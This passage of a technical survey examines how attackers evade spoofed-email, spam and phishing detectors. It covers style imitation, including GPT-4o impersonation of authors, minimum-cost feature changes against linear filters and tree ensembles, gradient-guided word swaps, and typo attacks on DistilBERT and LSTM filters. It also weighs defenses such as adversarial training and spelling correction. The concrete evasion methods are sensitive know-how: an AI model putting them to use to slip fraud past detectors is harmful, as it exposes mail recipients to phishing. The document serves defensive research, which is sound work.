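A copy of the detector might also help an attacker learn more about Ana. Gascon and colleagues combined sensitive details, such as server names, with a random value called a salt and stored only the hashes of the results. This protects the details from someone who sees only the hashes. A white-box attacker who also obtained the salt could hash likely server names and look for matches, much as Liang and colleagues did with the words in Chrome's phishing classifier.

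### Attackers who imitate on purpose

An older study, *That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014), came closer to testing an attacker who adapts. It introduced IdentityMailer, which checks emails as they leave an account to catch intruders. The system learns the owner's writing style, composition habits and usual contacts, and trains an SVM to separate the owner's emails from other people's. If an email looks wrong, the sender must enter a confirmation code. This takes only a few seconds, so IdentityMailer can tolerate far more false alarms than a detector that blocks incoming mail. A user with 1,000 sent emails would have to confirm about one email in 12, and a user with 8,000 about one in 58.

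Stringhini and Thonnard tested IdentityMailer against an attacker who had the victim's sent mail but not the trained model or the colleagues' emails. They took 546 real spearphishing emails (phishing aimed at particular people) and adjusted their features to resemble each of 148 Enron employees. The most successful attacker sent the email at the victim's busiest time, addressed it to the victim's most frequent contact, and used the victim's 20 most common function and business words in the usual proportions. This got 8.4% more emails through, but IdentityMailer still blocked about 82% for users with 1,000 sent emails.

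For 65 of the 148 users, the same imitation led the system to catch more of the emails than before. The attacker copied the victim's most common habits, but the system gave many of them little weight because they were also common among the victim's colleagues. The attacker did not have the list of weights, which a white-box attacker has. Stringhini and Thonnard concede that someone who broke into enough of the company's accounts could repeat the training and evade the system.

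The known-sender attacker of 2018 didn't have the weights either, but did much better than the attacker in the 2014 test. The two systems differ in many ways, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, one likely reason is that the 2018 fakes copied an email's whole structure, including the traits that mattered, while the 2014 attacker copied only a few habits, often the wrong ones. If an attacker copied every feature, a detector would have nothing to find. IdentityMailer could partly counter this by demanding confirmation whenever an email's features exactly match those of an earlier one, but an attacker could presumably avoid that check by changing one unimportant feature.

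Senders also differ in how recognizable they are. In *EmailProfiler*, Duman, Kalkan Cakmakci and colleagues (2016) combined headers with writing style on the recipient's side and found that about 50 emails per sender were enough for training. Across mail from 20 users, the detector's accuracy ranged from 67% to 100%. An average over many senders can therefore hide some whom the detector hardly protects.

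Later tests have mostly looked at writing style alone. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, Dube (2025) trained a small neural network for each of two Enron employees and reached accuracies of about 97% to 99%, but the fakes were easy to detect. Some were other people's emails, some were generic business fraud, and the rest were the employee's own emails, which GPT-4 had rewritten in the tone of the *New York Times* rather than in the employee's style. Even so, in one of the tests with 99% accuracy, the network rejected 3 of the employee's 73 genuine emails, a false-positive rate of 4%. Dube leaves deliberate evasion to future work.

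Language models could make imitation easy, but simple attempts have mostly failed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested six methods for checking authorship on texts that GPT-4o had rewritten in a person's style, using samples of that person's writing. The methods rejected most of the imitations under all four prompting strategies, and some rejected them more reliably than texts by other humans. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than people do, which probably made the imitations easier to detect. The methods were least confident about emails, the genre these detectors have to judge.

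GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models had similar trouble. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models available in January 2026 to imitate individual product reviewers, and most failed. Gemini 3 Pro did best, largely because it reused whole phrases and sentences from the samples. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably don't count this as real imitation of style, but the difference doesn't matter to an attacker who just wants an email delivered.

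In all these language-model tests, the model wrote its text without feedback from the system that would evaluate it. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open-source models fooled authorship-verification systems in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

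## Finding the cheapest change that evades a known classifier

The impersonators in those tests had to guess which habits the system checked. An attacker who has the detector's weights can instead search for the smallest set of changes that gets the email through.

### Evasion as an optimization problem

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the usual formulation: of all the inputs that the classifier passes, find the one that costs least to reach from the original. Email needs a second condition, because the attacker must be able to send the result and it must still serve its purpose. If x is the original email's feature vector and x′ is the changed one, the problem is:

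minimize cost(x, x′)

subject to: score(x′) ≤ threshold

and: x′ describes an email that the attacker can send and that still does its job

An email's minimum evasion cost is the lowest cost of any change that gets it past the detector and still serves the attacker's purpose. If no such change exists, the cost is infinite. Without the second condition, the lowest-cost change could be useless to the attacker. For example, an invoice fraud that no longer mentions money would pass most detectors but earn the attacker nothing.

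The simplest way to measure a change to an email is to count the features it alters. Zhang and colleagues define the hardness of evasion as the minimum number of feature changes needed to evade the classifier, averaged over many malicious emails. The minimum for each email also determines how many flagged emails the classifier still catches in the worst case, for any limit on the attacker. For example, if the attacker can change at most five features, a flagged email stays caught only if its minimum is above five.

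A spam filter might score an email by adding a constant to the weights of the words it contains, and flag any score above 0. If the constant is −0.5 and an email contains three suspicious words with weights 1.6, 1.1 and 0.9, its score is 3.1. The attacker can lower the score by removing these words or adding harmless ones, which have negative weights.

| Changes so far | Word removed | Score | Word added instead | Score |
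|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3.1 | | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | | | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | | | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | | | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The attacker can evade the filter with three changes by removing all three suspicious words. If the fraud needs those words, the attacker has to add harmless ones instead, which takes six changes. The filter is the same in both cases, so the minimum number of changes doubles only because the attacker can no longer remove those words.

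Both columns start with the largest weights, and no other choice can do better when all changes are equally hard to make. In a weighted sum, each change moves the score by the size of its weight, whatever else has changed. Two changes can therefore lower the score by at most 2.7, the sum of the two largest available weights (1.6 and 1.1). The score has to fall by 3.1, so no pair of changes is enough. The same reasoning works for any number of changes, so an attacker who knows the weights only has to make the changes in order from largest weight to smallest until the email passes.

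For the same reason, a linear filter with a few heavy weights is easy to evade. If the same total of 3.6 came from twelve words that weighed 0.3 each, the score would still be 3.1, but the attacker would have to remove eleven words instead of three. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of this called weight evenness, which ranges from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when every feature has the same weight.

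When changes have different costs, sorting them by how much they lower the score per unit of cost no longer guarantees the cheapest evasion. Suppose the score has to fall by 1.0. One change lowers it by 0.9 and costs 3, another lowers it by 1.0 and costs 4, and a third lowers it by 0.2 and costs 2. The first lowers the score most per unit of cost, but it falls 0.1 short. Adding the third is the cheapest way to make up the difference and brings the total cost to 5, while the second change alone is enough and costs 4.

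### Spam filters from 2004 to 2014

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was among the first systematic studies of this problem. It examined attacks on a naive Bayes spam filter, a linear classifier in which each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in spam and its probability in legitimate mail. The attacker knew everything about the filter. Each change to an email had a cost, and the attacker wanted the cheapest set of changes that together lowered the email's spam score to the threshold.

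When changes can have arbitrary costs, finding the cheapest evasion is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this by rounding the classifier's weights to a fixed grid. A program can then find the cheapest way to lower the score by one step, use that to find the cheapest way to lower it by two, and so on. A finer grid can make the answer as precise as needed, but the computation takes longer.

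The attacker also had a budget of 20 units per spam email, the value of getting one through, and would leave an email alone if disguising it took more than that. The experiments tried three sets of rules on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list.

| What the attacker could do | Spam emails missed, out of 481 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 |
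| Add up to 200 characters' worth of words | 477 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 |

The filter wrongly flagged two legitimate emails throughout. Finding the changes took under 5 milliseconds per email when every word or synonym counted equally toward the size of the change, and about half a second when longer words counted more. So a problem that is NP-hard in general can still be easy for the filters and emails an attacker actually faces.

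Dalvi and colleagues then built a second classifier to counter this attack. When an email looked legitimate, this classifier checked whether it was the easiest disguise for some likely spam. In the word-adding test, it missed 93 of the disguised spam emails, about as many as the original filter had missed without an attack, and flagged no legitimate mail.

This result is only partly reassuring because the simulated attacker still thought the original filter was in use. An attacker who knew about the second filter could probably evade it by adding a few more harmless words than necessary, since the email would then no longer be the cheapest disguise for any spam message. When the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, and false positives carried a very high penalty, their strategies never stabilized. Words that the spammer had added stopped counting as harmless, so the spammer dropped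 them, and after the next round of training they counted as harmless again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers rarely know the filter perfectly. They asked how close an attacker could get to the fewest changes needed to evade the filter by sending test emails and seeing only whether the filter blocked them. The attacker starts with one email that passes the filter and treats every difference between it and the intended spam as a change. The method undoes any change the email doesn't need in order to pass, then looks for pairs of changes that a single different change could replace. It stops when neither step can reduce the number of changes.

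If all changes count equally, the method never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes. If an email could pass with fewer than half as many changes, those changes would be more powerful on average, and at least one could replace two of the weakest changes in the current email. The method has already tried every such replacement without success, so no such email exists. The attacker also never has to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given yes-or-no feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, making it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

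Tests of the method used two linear filters trained on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labeled: naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy filter, which is a logistic regression. An attacker choosing from a 23,000-word dictionary typically needed 23 changes to evade naive Bayes and 10 to evade the maximum-entropy filter. More than half of the counts were within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

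The method needed a median of 261,000 test emails for naive Bayes, though, and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but made the changes somewhat larger. A white-box attacker needs no test emails and finds the exact minimum change. For a linear filter, then, the main benefit of knowing the weights may be that the attacker can plan in private, since the evading email would look much the same either way.

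In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words an attacker with no feedback would have to add. The figures in this table are for getting a typical blocked spam email through, and the ranges cover four collections of English text.

| Words the attacker adds | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The most frequent English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
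| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |

Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, perhaps because spammers were already using them as padding. When the attacker could send test emails, 30 well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. Choosing words by comparing how often they appear in English and in spam works because it resembles how naive Bayes calculates its weights. Lowd and Meek point out that someone with the same training data and settings could recover the naive Bayes filter's weights exactly.

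At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but its weights were easier to exploit. Its most negative feature supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score that a typical blocked spam email needed to get past the filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

In 2014, Biggio and colleagues reversed the problem by fixing the number of words the attacker could change and asking how low the score could go. The attacker works down the same sorted list but stops at the limit. The smallest limit that lets an email through is its minimum evasion cost. Raising the limit step by step shows how quickly a filter deteriorates, which is more informative than a single result.

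The eight linear filters tested combined two training methods with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They performed about equally well on unmodified mail, but all had failed completely by 50 changes, even at a false-positive rate of 10%.

### Why tree ensembles are harder to search

Sorting the weights works because a linear detector's features don't interact. Many detectors instead use ensembles of decision trees, such as the random forest in Imam's review. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, ending at a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds the trees' numbers and compares the total with a threshold.

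Suppose a tree lowers the score only if an email both replies to an earlier one and has Ana's usual header order. Neither change alone lowers the score, so an attacker who tests features one at a time sees no progress and may give up on both. The value of a change depends on the other changes, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is hard in general. Even deciding whether any input can get a positive score from a tree ensemble, regardless of the size of the change, is NP-complete. They proved this by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a classifier. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

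In the translation, each variable becomes a feature and each clause becomes a tree. A tree adds 1 to the score if its clause holds and subtracts the total number of trees if it doesn't. With 13 clauses, satisfying all of them gives a score of 13, while breaking even one gives at most 12 − 13 = −1. The score is therefore positive only if every clause holds, so a fast method for evading every tree ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

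The tree ensembles that people train are often much easier to search than ones built to encode logic puzzles. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which good general-purpose solvers can handle. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each question in the trees and another variable for each leaf. Its constraints keep the answers consistent with each other, select exactly one leaf per tree, and require the values of the selected leaves to add up to the opposite verdict. The solver then finds the smallest change that meets these constraints, ruling out whole groups of combinations that can't beat the best one so far.

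The experiment used classifiers that had to tell a 2 from a 6 in images of handwritten digits. The two tree ensembles were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, compared with 1.5% for two linear classifiers. But the theoretical hardness gave the ensembles no practical protection. Across 100 test images, they were consistently the easiest to evade under all four measures of cost.

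An exact search gives a defender more information than an ordinary attack does. If an attack finds a change that costs 10, the cheapest one might still cost only 3, whereas a solver that runs to completion rules out anything cheaper than the change it returns. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats this method as the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles for that reason, and notes that if the solver finds the program infeasible, no evading input exists. But exact searches don't always finish. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver was still running after a day on an ensemble they had trained to resist attacks. For a neural network and one other type of classifier, they had to use searches, mostly along the gradient, that find good changes but can't prove them cheapest.

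### From a feature vector to an email

Kantchelian and colleagues chose digits partly because each pixel can change without affecting the others. The features of an email are rarely so independent. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the general difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. There is usually no formula for converting a changed feature vector back into an email, and some vectors don't correspond to any email.

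The order of the header lines is a good example. In any email with one From line and one Date line, exactly one of Gascon and colleagues' features "From comes before Date" and "Date comes before From" is true, so an attacker can't change one without changing the other. A search that ignored the rules could also produce longer contradictions, such as a header in which From comes before To, To comes before Subject, and Subject comes before From.

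Counting changed features can also overstate how much an attacker has to do. In a header ordered From, To, Subject, Date, moving the Date line to the top reverses its order with each of the other three lines. This single edit changes six features. It makes more sense to count edits to the email and then work out their effect on the features.

Some of these rules are easy to add to an exact search. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to tell the solver that exactly one of a group of features must be present, which would handle each pair of header lines. Other rules concern what the attacker has access to. For the spoofed invoice from the toy detector, which scored 1.5 against a threshold of 0, they matter more than the weights:

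| Change | New score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Make the envelope and From domains match | −0.5 | Using Ana's domain in the envelope, or giving it up in the From line |
| Take the invoice out of the subject | 1.0 | Only a new subject line |
| Reply to an earlier email | 0.0 | A real conversation with Ben, or a false reference that the detector doesn't check |
| Match Ana's header order | −0.5 | An email from Ana |

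In theory, the attacker can evade the classifier with a single change, and any of three would work. An outsider who has never corresponded with Ana or Ben may be able to change only the subject line, which isn't enough.

The attacker writes both domains and can make them match, but putting example.com in the envelope makes SPF fail, because Ana's domain doesn't list the attacker's server. The toy detector ignores SPF. If it had a feature for SPF failures with a weight of +2.5, making the domains match would raise the score from 1.5 to 2.0. Researchers call such by-products side-effect features. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) discusses them for network traffic and adds that the best change an attacker can make in practice may not resemble the best change in theory.

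Directly changing features that other servers write, such as the last Received line and the SPF result, has infinite cost. The attacker can still influence them by sending from somewhere else, but that changes the server names, IP addresses and time zones together.

The Hotmail experiments give a rough idea of how much such limits matter. The filters used some header features as well as words, but the simulated attacker could start the search only by swapping words in the body. Lowd and Meek's method could not start in 16% of the attempts on naive Bayes and 28% of those on maximum entropy, because no such swap revealed a feature it could use. They expected that a real attacker would get around this by adjusting the subject line and a few other guessable properties, or by starting from different emails. Guessing would probably help much less against a detector that relied mainly on the delivery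 route.

One way to turn feature changes into real emails is to consider only changes that are easy to make, such as adding words. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) describes a "magic word" method that does this. The attacker first changes the feature vectors of some spam emails until a classifier passes them, even if no real email could have those features. The features that changed most indicate influential words. The attacker keeps only the words that appear in legitimate mail and never in spam, and adds them to real emails. The resulting emails can be sent, but the change is not necessarily the cheapest one, since the method discards every change that isn't an added word.

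The email has to be believable as well as deliverable. The spam studies counted words but didn't measure whether people would still respond. A spammer who needs one reply in a million may not mind thirty irrelevant words at the bottom, but in an invoice supposedly from Ana, they might reveal the fraud to Ben even after the detector has let it through.

### Replacing one feature with another

Deleting a suspicious word may ruin the message, and adding harmless ones may look odd. Replacing the word with a similar one can avoid both problems. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argue that the usual measures of how much an attacker has changed a message don't account for this. For example, the number of changed features is two (one deletion and one addition) whether the attacker replaces "money" with "cash" or with "Tuesday", although only "cash"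 preserves the email's meaning.

In the linear example, the three suspicious words weighed 1.6, 1.1 and 0.9. Suppose each has a synonym, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping all three brings the score to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the email passes. An attacker who has to keep the meaning now needs three changes instead of six. A substitute outside the filter's vocabulary would have a weight of zero, so using it would help the attacker as much as deleting the word. This is one reason reducing a detector's vocabulary can make it easier to evade.

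Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable features and counted only the substitution with the lowest penalty in each group. They then simulated attacks on classifiers of Enron email, letting the attacker alter letters within words. The attacks incurred much lower penalties than under the usual measure, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. An attacker with a fixed limit on the total penalty would therefore succeed more often than a test without substitution would suggest.

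In the 2004 experiments, replacing words with synonyms got 408 of the 481 spam emails through, while adding words got all of them through. Dalvi and colleagues took their synonyms from a fixed dictionary, which they noted offered few for each word. A present-day language model can rephrase whole sentences, so attackers now have far more substitutes than that test allowed.

### What cheap features do to an accurate detector

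Accurate classifiers can still have a very low minimum evasion cost if they rely on features that are easy to change. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured this for phishing websites in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. Their data described 11,055 sites by 30 features, each set to −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). They trained four classifiers, from a logistic regression to large tree ensembles, and all had a near-perfect area under the curve, between 0.979 and 0.995.

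They then rated every change by how long it would take. A change that the attacker could make within a day counted as one unit, and a change that would take weeks counted as four.

| Kind of feature | One step toward legitimate | From suspicious to legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as links, forms and the security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Domain registration and search listing | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure, such as domain age, DNS records and traffic | 4 | 8 |

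An exact search found the minimum-cost evasion for each of 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught. The median minimum evasion cost was 2 for every classifier, which corresponds to fully repairing one surface feature or moving two of them by one step each. With all 30 features in use, all 300 sites had an evasion within the maximum budget of 18.

The evasions were also very similar. Three features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes, depending on the classifier. In the tree ensemble that Allagan and colleagues examined more closely, these were where the page's links led, the state of its certificate, and where its forms sent their data. The attacker rarely changed the expensive features, because changing cheap ones was usually enough to compensate.

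A detector with eight features, mostly about infrastructure, did no better at first. It still included the certificate, where nearly every cheapest evasion began, and the median stayed at 2. The result improved only when the rules also barred the attacker from turning a suspicious infrastructure feature into a fully legitimate one. Then 17% to 19% of the sites had no evasion against the three tree ensembles, but every site still had one against the logistic regression. For the sites that the attacker could still disguise, the median remained 2.

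Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing the features limits robustness, whatever the type of classifier. They support this with a short proof that if one change at the lowest cost is enough to evade a classifier on a given share of sites, then at least that share has a minimum evasion cost no higher than that. This is true almost by definition, and the share depends on the classifier. No change would evade a classifier that flagged every site, though such a classifier would be useless. The better evidence is that four quite different classifiers had the same median evasion cost, although the middle half of the sites cost 1 to 2 to disguise from the logistic regression and 2 to 3 from two of the tree ensembles.

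The simulated attacker could only make suspicious features look more legitimate, and couldn't add anything new to a page. An attacker with more freedom would need the same effort or less. But the team changed feature values without building the corresponding web pages, so some evasions might be harder to carry out than estimated.

### Prices for a spoofed email

The median of 2 doesn't apply to email. It depends on website features, a dataset that Allagan and colleagues acknowledge is dated, and the feature costs they chose. When they doubled the cost of the surface features, the median doubled to 4. None of these studies measured the minimum evasion cost of a detector built for spoofed email.

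The imbalance between features that are easy to change and those that are hard to forge probably carries over. Anyone can reword an email in a minute, but few attackers can send one through Ana's servers. If a detector adds up both kinds of evidence, a convincing text may make up for a suspicious route, much as a valid certificate made up for a suspicious domain. Adding hard-to-forge features would then help less than their individual strength suggests, unless the easily changed features could no longer outweigh them.

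Email also needs more than one price list, because attackers start with different advantages:

| Feature of the email | Outsider | Known-sender attacker | Intruder in Ana's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Cheap | Cheap, with samples to copy | Cheap, with all her mail to copy |
| Header order and attachment format | Guesswork | Cheap to copy | Free if the intruder uses her mail program |
| Delivery route | Very expensive | Very expensive | Free |

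The same detector could therefore be costly for an outsider to evade and almost free for an intruder, even if both knew every weight.

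## Attacks on neural networks and language models that read email

Attackers can change an email's wording more easily than any other part of it, and many detectors process the wording with a neural network. Sorting the weights works against a linear filter but not against a neural network, because in a network the effect of each word depends on the words around it. An attacker who has the network's weights can use the gradient instead.

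### How a gradient ranks possible edits

A neural text classifier turns each word, or each character, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It learns these lists in training, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The rest of the network calculates a score from these numbers, so the gradient has one entry for each number, which shows how a small change to that number would change the score.

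Suppose a word has the embedding e, a possible replacement has the embedding e′, and g is the part of the gradient for that position in the email. The estimated effect of the swap is:

change in score ≈ g · (e′ − e)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For a linear detector the estimate is exact, because g is the list of weights. For a neural network it is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a word is rarely small. In this made-up example, g is (2.0, −0.5) and the word "invoice" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2).

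| Replacement for "invoice" | Embedding | Estimated change | Change when the network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| bill | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| document | (0.2, 0.4) | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| banana | (−0.3, 0.9) | −2.75 | −1.9 |

The estimate ranks "banana" highly, but using that word would ruin the fraud. It also greatly overrates "document", and the attacker discovers this only by running the network on the changed email.

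An attacker can change an image in tiny steps along the gradient, because a slightly darker pixel is still a valid pixel. But a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a tiny change to the list for "invoice" produces one that matches no word, so the attacker has to swap in real words instead. With 200 words in the email and 30,000 in the vocabulary, there are about 6 million single swaps and 18 trillion pairs of swaps. The attacker can rank all the single swaps with one gradient calculation, test the most promising ones, keep the best, and repeat with a new gradient. A beam search keeps several partly changed emails at each step, in case the best first swap leads nowhere. Neither method can show that no evasion with fewer swaps exists.

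Bin Liang's group, which had earlier reverse-engineered Chrome's phishing filter, published one of the first attacks of this kind in 2017. It used gradients to find the phrases that mattered most to a classifier, then inserted, altered or removed phrases. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) ranked single-character changes by their estimated effect. For changing an "a" to a "b", the estimate is the gradient for "b" at that position minus the gradient for "a". Both groups attacked classifiers of text other than email, such as news articles.

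An attacker without the weights can hide one word at a time and see how the score changes, which takes one query per word. Most recent experiments on email use black-box attackers like this one. A white-box attacker would do at least as well and might do better, so a failed black-box attack is little evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do.

### Six neural spam filters

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six kinds of neural network on three public collections of spam and legitimate mail, each with about 9,000 to 75,000 emails. One was an LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a running memory of them. Another added an attention layer, which gives some words more influence than others. The other four were a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words; a plain "dense" network; a small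 transformer; and DistilBERT, a compact language model already trained on a large body of general text.

The attacker saw scores from the LSTM filter but not its weights. The simplest method, which was also the most damaging overall, gave the LSTM each word on its own, recorded how strongly the word suggested spam, and used these scores to decide which words to alter. The attacker used the LSTM as a surrogate model for the other five filters. The table gives each filter's accuracy on the Enron collection when the attack could alter 3% of the words.

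| Filter | No attack | Words made unrecognizable | Words deleted | Letters inserted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 64.4% | 96.3% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 97.4% |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 97.1% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 96.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 96.6% |
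| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 93.8% |

DistilBERT's performance dropped as much as the LSTM's, even though the attacker had used the LSTM to choose which words to target. Substituting synonyms had little effect, but many of the chosen words had no available synonym, so the attack left most of the text unchanged.

The strongest attack overall was also not the worst case for every filter. When Hotoğlu and colleagues instead chose words by masking each one in its context and measuring the effect, the dense network's accuracy fell to 74.9%, lower than any figure in its row of the table.

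These figures don't show how much spam would get through, because the attacks altered legitimate emails as well as spam, and a spammer has no control over other people's legitimate mail. The study is also inconsistent about which errors increased: it describes most of the new errors in the table as spam that passed, but its definition of a false positive and the sizes of the two classes suggest that they were legitimate emails the filters flagged. The researchers concede that it is hard to check whether a heavily altered spam email still works as spam.

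In a separate test, GPT-3.5 wrote 500 spam emails and 500 ordinary ones. Five of the filters trained on the Enron collection classified only 32% to 46% of them correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while DistilBERT classified 71% correctly. Nobody had optimized these emails against the filters. The filters probably did poorly largely because the emails looked unlike the old mail in the training data.

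### Why two detectors scored 64%

Researchers often expect language models to be harder to fool than models based on word counts, because language models take context into account. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compared DistilBERT with a logistic regression that weighs words and word pairs by how often they occur. Both learned from a collection of 82,255 emails, although DistilBERT used only 50,000. The paper then tested both on 275 altered emails (163 phishing and 112 legitimate) that Gholampour and Verma had produced with four standard attack programs for a 2023 study.

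| Measure | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test mail | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy, altered emails | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| True-positive rate, ordinary phishing | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| True-positive rate, program-generated phishing | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| True-positive rate, altered phishing | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| False-positive rate, ordinary legitimate mail | 1.6% | 0.7% |
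| False-positive rate, altered legitimate mail | 69.6% | 75.9% |

Most of the fall to 64% comes from false alarms on altered legitimate mail. A detector that flagged all 275 emails would have scored 59%. Both detectors still caught about nine in ten of the altered phishing emails, slightly more than they caught in a separate set of 5,000 program-generated phishing emails that were not designed to evade detection.

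Ahmed and Pourmoafi didn't test the 275 emails in their original form, so some of the false alarms may have come from unfamiliar mail rather than from the alterations. The attack programs had also altered the emails years earlier, without targeting either of these detectors, whereas a white-box attacker would search for changes that fool the specific detector under attack. The result is therefore not good evidence that either detector would still catch nine in ten phishing emails in the worst case.

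The two detectors that Ahmed and Pourmoafi compared made 75 of their roughly 100 errors on the same emails, even though their most influential words didn't overlap at all in the examples examined. Using different evidence didn't make their failures independent, so adding a second text detector may not catch most of what the first one misses.

### Typos and the defenses against them

Misspelling a word can hide it from a detector while leaving it readable to a person. One defense is to train on damaged text. Another is to use the gradient during training, as Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, did with DistilBERT. At each step, the training program moved the embeddings a short distance in the direction that would most increase the error:

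δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the error, ‖g‖ is its length, and ε, set to 0.01, controls the size of the move. The model then learned from both the original and the shifted embeddings. The data contained about 18,650 emails, and the test damaged a growing share of their characters.

| Training method | No damage | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
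| Shifted embeddings | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Random typos | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Shifting the embeddings helped surprisingly little, because a typo usually makes DistilBERT split the word into different fragments, each with its own embedding, rather than moving the word's embedding a short distance. Training on typos helped far more because the test also used typos. But the test typos were random, so even the 93.2% is an average over accidental errors, whereas an attacker would alter the words that matter most.

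Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, tested networks that read one character at a time, so they don't depend on recognizing whole words. A black-box attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in a phishing email. Under attack, the best network's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.0%, and another's fell from 96.6% to 96.0%. The figures for a third network contradict each other. After training on altered phishing emails, the first two networks reached 98.6% and 98.1% under attack, higher than their original accuracy on unaltered email.

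That improvement is suspicious because the training program had altered 40% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones, so the networks could learn that strange spelling is itself a sign of phishing. This helps only against an attacker who misspells words. Chiper and Ionescu don't report how the retrained networks did on unaltered emails, where any harm from retraining would show.

Spelling correction tries to undo an attacker's changes to the text before the detector reads the email. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, added a spelling corrector and a program that splits run-together words. They describe their attacks as having full access to the classifiers, but the searches worked by querying the classifiers, as a black-box attacker would.

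Before the attack, a logistic regression trained on text run through a corrector caught 443 of 498 phishing emails. An attack program called DeepWordBug got 431 of those 443 past it, using an average of 78 queries per email and changing 22% of the words. After the researchers ran the corrector on the 431 emails, the classifier caught 406 of them again. A similar classifier without the corrector recovered only 67 of 423.

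The repair worked well because the attack program selected its changes using the classifier alone, and the corrector then undid most of them. An attacker who knew the whole system would include the corrector in the search and keep only the changes that survived it. For example, replacing one correctly spelled word with another gives a spelling corrector nothing to fix. Without the corrector, the classifiers trained on corrected text were mostly no harder to fool than the others, and DeepWordBug's success rate against the neural network rose from 69% to 95%.

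On mail from a later period, the correction raised the neural network's true-positive rate from 90.1% to 93.1%, but the accuracy figures that Kulal and colleagues report imply that it also raised the false-positive rate from about 3.6% to 5.5%. In Ben's mailbox of 10,000 legitimate emails, that would mean about 190 more false alarms.

### Instructions inside the email

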